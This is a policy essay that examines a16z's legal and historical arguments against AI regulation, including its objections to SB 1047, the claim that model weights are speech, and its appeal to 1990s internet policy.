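Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, wrote on a16z's website that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. That was wrong, because the bill asked for "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. The firm evidently knew this by August, when a16z (2024) quoted the definition in a letter to Wiener signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. In the letter, the firm instead objected that developers could not tell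 how much assurance short of certainty would be enough. This is a reasonable objection to a law with heavy penalties.

The firm's warnings about criminal liability were misleading. Midha spoke of founders risking jail to advance AI, but the criminal penalty was for perjury, which Lovely describes as intentionally lying to the government. Ramaswamy conceded in the letter that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but he worried that executives would have to swear to predictions about uncertain risks and that their lawyers would make them list every conceivable danger.

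The dispute over open models is harder to settle. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, and critics said nobody could do this once other people had copies. Wiener replied that the duty had never covered modified versions outside the developer's control, and that an amendment had made this clear. a16z accepted the point about modified versions but read the text as still covering the original model, wherever it was running. If that reading was right, the bill had a drafting flaw, but a few more words could have fixed it.

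The campaign also made a bad comparison with the 1990s. Midha's interviewer claimed that an Apple Macintosh G4 from that decade had enough computing power to count as a national security threat under the bill, and Midha called this "a great historical example". But the old export rules on supercomputers limited how fast a machine could calculate, while SB 1047 counted the total operations used to train a model. A G4 performing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to reach the bill's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

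Ramaswamy used the same history more carefully, pointing out that the supercomputer limits would catch today's smartphones, so a fixed threshold can soon cover far more than lawmakers intended. The bill's $100 million condition partly addressed this objection, since a model would fall outside the bill once it cost less than that to train.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of the settings where people use them. His veto left the constitutional questions undecided.

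### Whether weights express anything

Ramaswamy did not use the "code is speech" argument in his letter. His constitutional objections were that the bill burdened interstate trade, reached developers with no connection to California and was too vague. Andreessen had put the argument in popular terms in 2023, as a freedom to write and post code. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) attributes the legal version, which cites Bernstein, to unnamed critics of SB 1047.

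These three law professors disagree about whether the bill was good policy but agree that the speech objection to it is weak. The judges in *Bernstein* and *Junger* protected source code because people write it to communicate with other people. Model weights have no human author and no human readers. Leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin working out what happens inside one medium-sized model. Someone who publishes weights is therefore not normally sending a message that the recipients could understand.

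They add that SB 1047 restricted weights because of what a model could do. Courts have upheld such restrictions even on source code, as in *Corley*, and source code expresses much more than weights do. So if a judge found some expression in the weights, intermediate scrutiny would apply, and preventing mass casualties is plainly an important interest. They accept that the First Amendment would forbid some AI laws, such as one that stopped chatbots from criticising the government. They also think a regulator would break the law if it rejected all safety certificates without reading them.

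The test they use for expression is a little too strict, because it requires a particular message that viewers would probably understand. As the Sixth Circuit noted, the Supreme Court has called Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse unquestionably protected, though neither has an obvious message. Weights still differ from paintings, because almost nobody looks at weights. A developer would do better to argue that it made expressive choices about how the model should talk and what it should refuse to do. This argument would be strongest for a model trained to present a particular outlook and weak for one that designs proteins.

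A scientist has a better reply, based more on the act of publishing than on the file's contents. Researchers release weights alongside their papers so that others can check the results. The Ninth Circuit gave a similar reason for protecting Snuffle, noting that cryptographers test one another's ideas by running the code. Lee Tien, one of Bernstein's lawyers, developed this argument in an article that treated publishing software as a "speech act". In his reply, *Encryption Source Code* (2000), the legal scholar Robert Post summarises Tien's position as a presumption that the First Amendment covers speech acts in general.

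This reply could bring the release of weights under the First Amendment, but judges would probably still apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule about dangerous capabilities. The outcome would then depend on evidence of the model's marginal risk.

Users may have rights of their own. In *California and other states are rushing to regulate AI* (2024), the free speech organisation FIRE cites a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that the Constitution protects a right to receive information. FIRE argues that the law should treat AI like the printing press, and that the government cannot regulate a press any more than the words it prints. This goes too far, because a printing press cannot help its owner break into a hospital's computers. The narrower point that people use AI to learn and write is sound. It would also have been a better objection than "code is speech" to the June 2026 order against Anthropic,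 which did not concern published weights.

In May 2025, a Florida judge considered the right to receive speech in a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI, a chatbot company in which a16z had invested. She was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output.

*Bernstein* is most useful against licensing. If the government required a permit to publish weights, and a judge accepted that publishing them was close enough to expression, the requirement would have to pass more than intermediate scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit explained that a permit system for speech also needs clear criteria, a short deadline and prompt court review, even when the government has no interest in the ideas expressed. Without these safeguards, officials could defend a ban only by proving that publication would cause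 direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

SB 1047 would have been hard to attack on this ground because developers would have certified their own models under a standard written into the bill, without waiting for an official's permission. The closest parallel was a new state agency's power, from 2027, to change which models the bill covered, which Ramaswamy criticised as "unchecked discretion".

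### The right not to speak

Andreessen's firm has since made a different First Amendment argument, against laws that require companies to publish information about their models. Axios reported that by April 2025 the firm was telling lawmakers such laws could be unconstitutional. The firm relied on a Supreme Court statement that unduly burdensome disclosure rules can chill protected commercial speech.

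a16z's *AI and the First Amendment*, a discussion between its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, and three appellate lawyers, explains the doctrine. The government may generally require purely factual and uncontroversial statements, such as nutrition labels. Judges are more sceptical when a law makes a company give opinions on a disputed subject. Paul Mezzina, one of the lawyers, cited California laws that required social media companies to report on risks to children, drug companies to explain their prices and large businesses to describe their climate risks. Courts struck down some of these laws and upheld others.

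This argument defends companies that do not want to disclose risks, not people who want to release weights, as the publication argument does. This argument does not depend on whether weights are speech, because a risk report consists of ordinary sentences. Salib and his colleagues' main point therefore does not rebut it, and *Bernstein* gives it little support. It also protects large closed laboratories at least as well as the small open developers a16z says it speaks for.

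A compelled-speech argument might have been a better challenge to SB 1047 than "code is speech". The bill required developers to describe the nature and size of the harms that their models might cause, and experts disagree sharply about those harms. California could have replied that a report on a company's own safety tests is factual.

The argument is weaker against simpler rules. William Jay, another of the lawyers on a16z's panel, thought companies would have the least chance against plain government warnings, such as a notice telling users how long they have been talking to a chatbot. a16z accepts some compulsory disclosure. It has proposed that developers of base models provide a fact sheet called "AI Model Facts", with details such as the release date and when training stopped. It suggested adding test results once the industry has well-established standards, but did not say who should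 set them.

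## Clinton-era internet policy as a model for AI

On 1 July 1997 the Clinton White House issued *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a plan for how governments should treat business on the internet, which a16z now wants to copy for AI. At the time, the administration was still defending its encryption rules in court against Daniel Bernstein. Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser to Clinton, directed work on the framework across 18 federal agencies. According to the law firm Wiley, Rein & Fielding (1997), he described the framework as a commitment by government not to act.

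The Framework had five principles:

1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
3. Where they had to step in, they should aim for a legal environment that was predictable, minimal, consistent and simple.
4. They should recognise that rules written for telephones and broadcasting might not fit the internet.
5. They should treat electronic commerce as a global market.

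Clinton directed the heads of federal departments to follow these principles (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997). Congress never voted on them, so a later president could drop them. In a joint statement with Australia, the Clinton White House (1998) added that governments should use a "light touch" where they had to regulate.

This restraint had conditions. The Framework preferred self-regulation on privacy but promised to reconsider if that failed, and it warned that the government might have to act to protect children's data. It considered government action appropriate for consumer protection. Although a16z treats the Framework as a model of restraint, the document also promoted encryption with key recovery, which was part of the policy that Andreessen treats as overreach.

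People usually group three laws with the Framework. The Telecommunications Act of February 1996 opened local telephone markets to competition. Section 230, part of that act, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998 barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online sales. Congress repeatedly renewed the law and made it permanent in 2016.

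### "The Deal" and what it included

Andreessen remembers the politics of the period more than its laws. In his Hoover Institution interview, he said that essentially everybody he knew in Silicon Valley believed in the Deal, his name for the unspoken bargain between founders and the government. When the interviewer suggested that the government also left founders alone, Andreessen agreed but added that Clinton and Gore were "extremely enthusiastic about high tech".

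By Andreessen's account, the Deal lasted until 2012 and began to break down in 2013, when young employees at social media companies started pressing for rules against hate speech and misinformation. This helps explain why he ended up supporting Trump after backing Clinton, Gore, Kerry and Obama. His account reveals little about regulation, because he mostly misses the esteem of politicians and journalists. In a Fortune (2026) essay, a writer who met him in the mid-1990s remembers "a cheerful, fresh-faced internet idealist" and contrasts him with the Andreessen who wrote the 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists "tech ethics" among the ideas of "The Enemy".

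Besides admiring the industry, the government helped fund its early technology. Andreessen and his colleagues wrote Mosaic at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a publicly funded laboratory at the University of Illinois. In 1994 the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave the centre a large grant to keep developing the browser (Gurri, 2025, *Marc Andreessen Is a Traitor*). Gurri's essay is an angry reply to leaked messages in which Andreessen disparaged Stanford and MIT, but Andreessen's praise for Gore shows that the two men agree on the value of public funding.

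In May 1998 the Clinton administration's Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft, Netscape's main rival, partly for using its control of Windows to stop computer makers and internet providers from promoting Netscape's browser. Netscape said Microsoft had proposed dividing the browser market at a June 1995 meeting, and Andreessen's notes of that meeting became evidence at the trial. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but it overturned an order to break up the company. By then AOL had owned Netscape for two years. The lawsuit fits a16z's approach fairly well because it applied a general law to harmful conduct, but it also shows that the government did not leave the industry alone.

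### Preemption and the 1996 bargain

Andreessen's firm wants Congress to set any rules for AI models and to stop the states from setting their own, which lawyers call preemption. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (February 2025) proposed that the federal government regulate the design, construction and performance of models, while the states kept enforcing their general laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection. He warned that small companies could not afford to follow a patchwork of state rules, and mentioned a temporary moratorium on state AI laws as one option. His precedent was the 1996 Telecommunications Act, which he said Congress passed "to account for the rise of the internet".

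Two people who worked on telecommunications policy at the time remember the Telecommunications Act of 1996 differently. a16z interviewed both for *Beyond Preemption*. Adam Thierer, then an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, said that the act "largely forgot about the internet", apart from its rules on indecency. Blair Levin, then chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), described it as a bargain over telephones. The regional phone companies known as the Baby Bells wanted to sell long-distance calls and video. In return, they had to let competitors use their local networks and had to satisfy a 14-point checklist before entering the long-distance market.

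Congress limited the states' powers because it feared that state regulators would protect the Bells from this competition. It left the FCC to write 110 sets of rules, which Levin called "not exactly deregulation". The companies with the most market power took on new duties in exchange for new freedoms, and federal rules replaced the state rules that Congress overrode.

Levin thinks today's proposals for AI lack the federal half of that bargain. He complained that Congress wants to stop states from regulating AI without setting rules of its own. Thierer answered that Congress may deliberately leave a field unregulated, and Levin agreed that it has that power. A better precedent for Thierer is the Internet Tax Freedom Act, in which Congress barred state taxes without replacing them with a federal one. But that law covered only certain taxes, and states kept their power to protect consumers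 online. A 2025 House proposal would have halted most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

The firm also makes a constitutional argument that does not depend on Congress. Introducing a discussion of who should regulate AI, a16z warned that states risk exceeding their authority when they set rules for how developers build models, because those rules would bind the whole industry. The argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states.

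Levin cites a little-remembered FCC rule that stopped local phone companies, the Bells, from charging internet providers for each minute of a dial-up call. The Bells lobbied Congress to reverse it, and AOL's chief executive, Steve Case, responded with a campaign that Levin thinks produced about 400,000 emails. Without per-minute charges, internet providers could offer a flat monthly price, and their customers could stay online as long as they liked. "We didn't regulate it, but we regulated on behalf of it," Levin said of the internet. In AI, the owners of advanced chips and data centres hold a position somewhat like that of the Bells. A policy modelled on the 1996 act might require them to serve small developers on fair terms.

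### Did the law regulate only the use of software?

The principle "regulate use, not development" rests on the claim that governments have long regulated technology by how people use it. Perault (2025) makes this claim in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, citing TCP/IP, HTTP and SMTP, the technical standards that carry internet traffic, web pages and email. Lawmakers put no obligations on their developers, but anyone who used them to commit a crime was still liable. He compares this to the law on hammers, which punishes people who attack someone with a hammer but doesn't tell manufacturers how to make one.

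Ramaswamy gave malware as another example in a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), a discussion with Perault and the a16z partner Martin Casado. He said that writing malicious software is not in itself a crime, because security testers need the same techniques, but that sending it to break into other people's computers is.

These are fair examples, but they leave out much of what Clinton's government did in the same years.

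| Measure | What the government did | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption export controls | Required a licence to send strong encryption abroad | The product |
| Clipper chip, 1993 | Promoted an encryption chip with built-in government access | The product's design |
| Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, 1994 | Made phone companies build networks that police could tap | The product's design |
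| Communications Decency Act, 1996 | Made it a crime to show indecent material to minors online | Use |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, 1998 | Banned the making and distribution of tools for breaking copy protection | The product |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, 1998 | Required parents' consent before websites collected data from children under 13 | Use |

Andreessen's firm maintains that American law always left the development of software alone. Export controls, his own favourite example, contradict that claim most plainly, because they restricted the browser itself, regardless of how buyers meant to use it. He can't easily cite those controls as a warning while his firm makes this claim.

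With the Clipper chip, the government went further and tried to influence the design of encryption products. The National Security Agency developed the chip to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and would combine the halves when police had legal authority to listen. Companies were free to use other encryption within the United States, but the administration hoped that its own purchases would make Clipper the standard. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government abandoned the plan.

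The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the Hollywood studios used against Eric Corley, bans a tool like Corley's even if nobody has yet copied a film with it. That makes the law closer to Ramaswamy's malware example, and it supports the opposite conclusion.

A more defensible version of a16z's claim would be that the government did regulate products and usually regretted it. Casado came close to this in *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst* (2024), a Fortune column in which he wrote that attempts to regulate mathematics or put back doors into encryption had failed every time. But he also thought export restrictions on computer chips had brought "limited but likely positive outcomes", and he praised the extension of lawful wiretapping to computer systems. Both policies govern equipment. If some rules on products work and others fail, tradition alone cannot show whether a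 rule on AI models would work.

Rules on how a technology is used can also fail. In June 1997, five days before the Framework appeared, the Supreme Court struck down the main parts of the Communications Decency Act because they would have kept adults from lawful speech. Section 230 was in the same part of the 1996 act but survived, since nobody had challenged it. Thierer called its survival one of the country's "most momentous accidents of history".

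### Who deserves credit for the internet boom

Thierer thinks the Clinton policy was a triumph. In the R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (2024), he credits it with an American digital economy that made up 10% of GDP in 2022, and notes that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American. He blames Europe's stricter rules for its lack of comparable firms. Rinehart takes a similar view in *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better* (2024). He calls the approach "minimally viable regulation", in which a government starts with a few essential rules and changes them as it learns.

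The comparison with Europe is evidence for light-touch regulation, but the United States also had a larger market with one main language, more venture capital and a long head start in computing. China is also a complication, because its internet companies grew huge under tight political control, though the government also kept many foreign rivals out.

Historians give more credit to public money. *The Valley and the “Swamp”* (Hackford, 2019) reports a discussion between the historian Margaret O'Mara and Tom Kalil, who led technology initiatives in Clinton's White House. O'Mara traced Silicon Valley's growth to government spending on the Cold War and the space race. Kalil added that the government was a reliable early customer for computer chips, although companies still had to turn research into good products with their own money.

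The economist Shane Greenstein credits both markets and public policy for the web's success. Greenstein (2001) found that the web thrived because many independent companies made their own decisions. But he thought the National Science Foundation was lucky to open internet access to private business just as the web created a huge new use for it. Officials who repeated the policy with another technology could not count on the same timing.

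The media scholar Matthew Crain accepts that the policy built an industry but objects to the kind it built. *Profit over Privacy* (Crain, 2021) argues that leaving the internet to the market was a political choice, which officials made in close contact with business while largely excluding civil society groups. With few limits on collecting personal data, advertising networks such as DoubleClick began tracking people across the web. Campaigners then asked Congress to make companies obtain consent first, but the advertising industry defeated them. Google at first sold advertisements without collecting data on its users, but began collecting it after buying DoubleClick.

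Crain's history is persuasive about how the tracking business won, but an early privacy law might not have prevented today's complaints about social media. A network that collected little data could still spread rumours or keep teenagers up at night.

### Social media and the cost of waiting

Many lawmakers now say that they waited too long to regulate social media and do not want to repeat the mistake with AI. When Perault raised this with his colleagues in January 2026, Casado replied that social media is a use of the internet, and that a government could regulate that use without touching the underlying technology. He added that hardly anyone thinks the harm from social media was a reason to stop internet research. He conceded that the government might have been too timid about social media.

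This is a good answer to anyone who cites Facebook as a reason to license AI models, but it does not address the complaint about delay. Ramaswamy responded to that complaint by saying it was "kind of a fairy tale" to claim that anyone could have foreseen how social media would develop when the internet began. He thought lawmakers could act only once the risks had emerged.

In 1998, many people foresaw that websites would collect personal data and might abuse it, even though nobody could have predicted Facebook. The Framework said so in the summer of 1997, when the Federal Trade Commission also held four days of hearings on privacy. Crain told Hendrix (2022), in *The Privacy Imperative*, that the dangers were known and that policymakers chose to let the market deal with them. The children's privacy law shows that Congress could write a rule in time, and it still applies to services that did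 not exist when it passed. A similar law for adults would have been the kind a16z says it favours, because it would have governed conduct without naming a particular technology.

Waiting for evidence of harm before regulating works better for some risks than for others. If websites mishandle data, the damage builds up slowly and lawmakers can still correct it, although the industry may by then be strong enough to resist. If an AI model helped someone release an engineered virus, the first clear evidence might be an epidemic, which prosecuting the culprit would not undo.

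The firm's position leaves some room for this. Casado said it would make sense to forbid a method of development if someone showed that the method itself was damaging. Ramaswamy agreed that knowingly building Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, would call for a different conversation, but said engineers increasingly doubted that today's systems were anything like it. "Regulate use, not development" is thus a default that evidence could overturn. *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), another article from the firm, puts the burden of proof on regulators.

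Casado has reason to ask for evidence. People once thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and far stronger models have since been in use for years without the disaster they feared. He also cites the computer scientist Dawn Song, who considers the marginal risk of AI an open research question. But a risk that nobody has measured could be large, and false alarms about a weak model are poor evidence that a stronger one is safe. Five months after the discussion, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to organisations it had vetted. It had evidently found a risk through testing, before anyone was hurt.

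A law could require developers to run such tests before they release their most capable models. That would produce the evidence Casado wants, but it would also regulate development, which could burden small companies. Casado said that one investor had just withdrawn a funding offer from a startup because of uncertainty about future rules, and that the startup would probably fail. Requiring tests only for the most expensive models would spare most startups, though not the few that try to compete with the leading laboratories.

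The Framework offers a little support for this middle course. It advised against rigid rules for electronic money at such an early stage and recommended monitoring experiments case by case. It also accepted that the government might later have to ensure payment systems were safe and sound, because the market alone might not.
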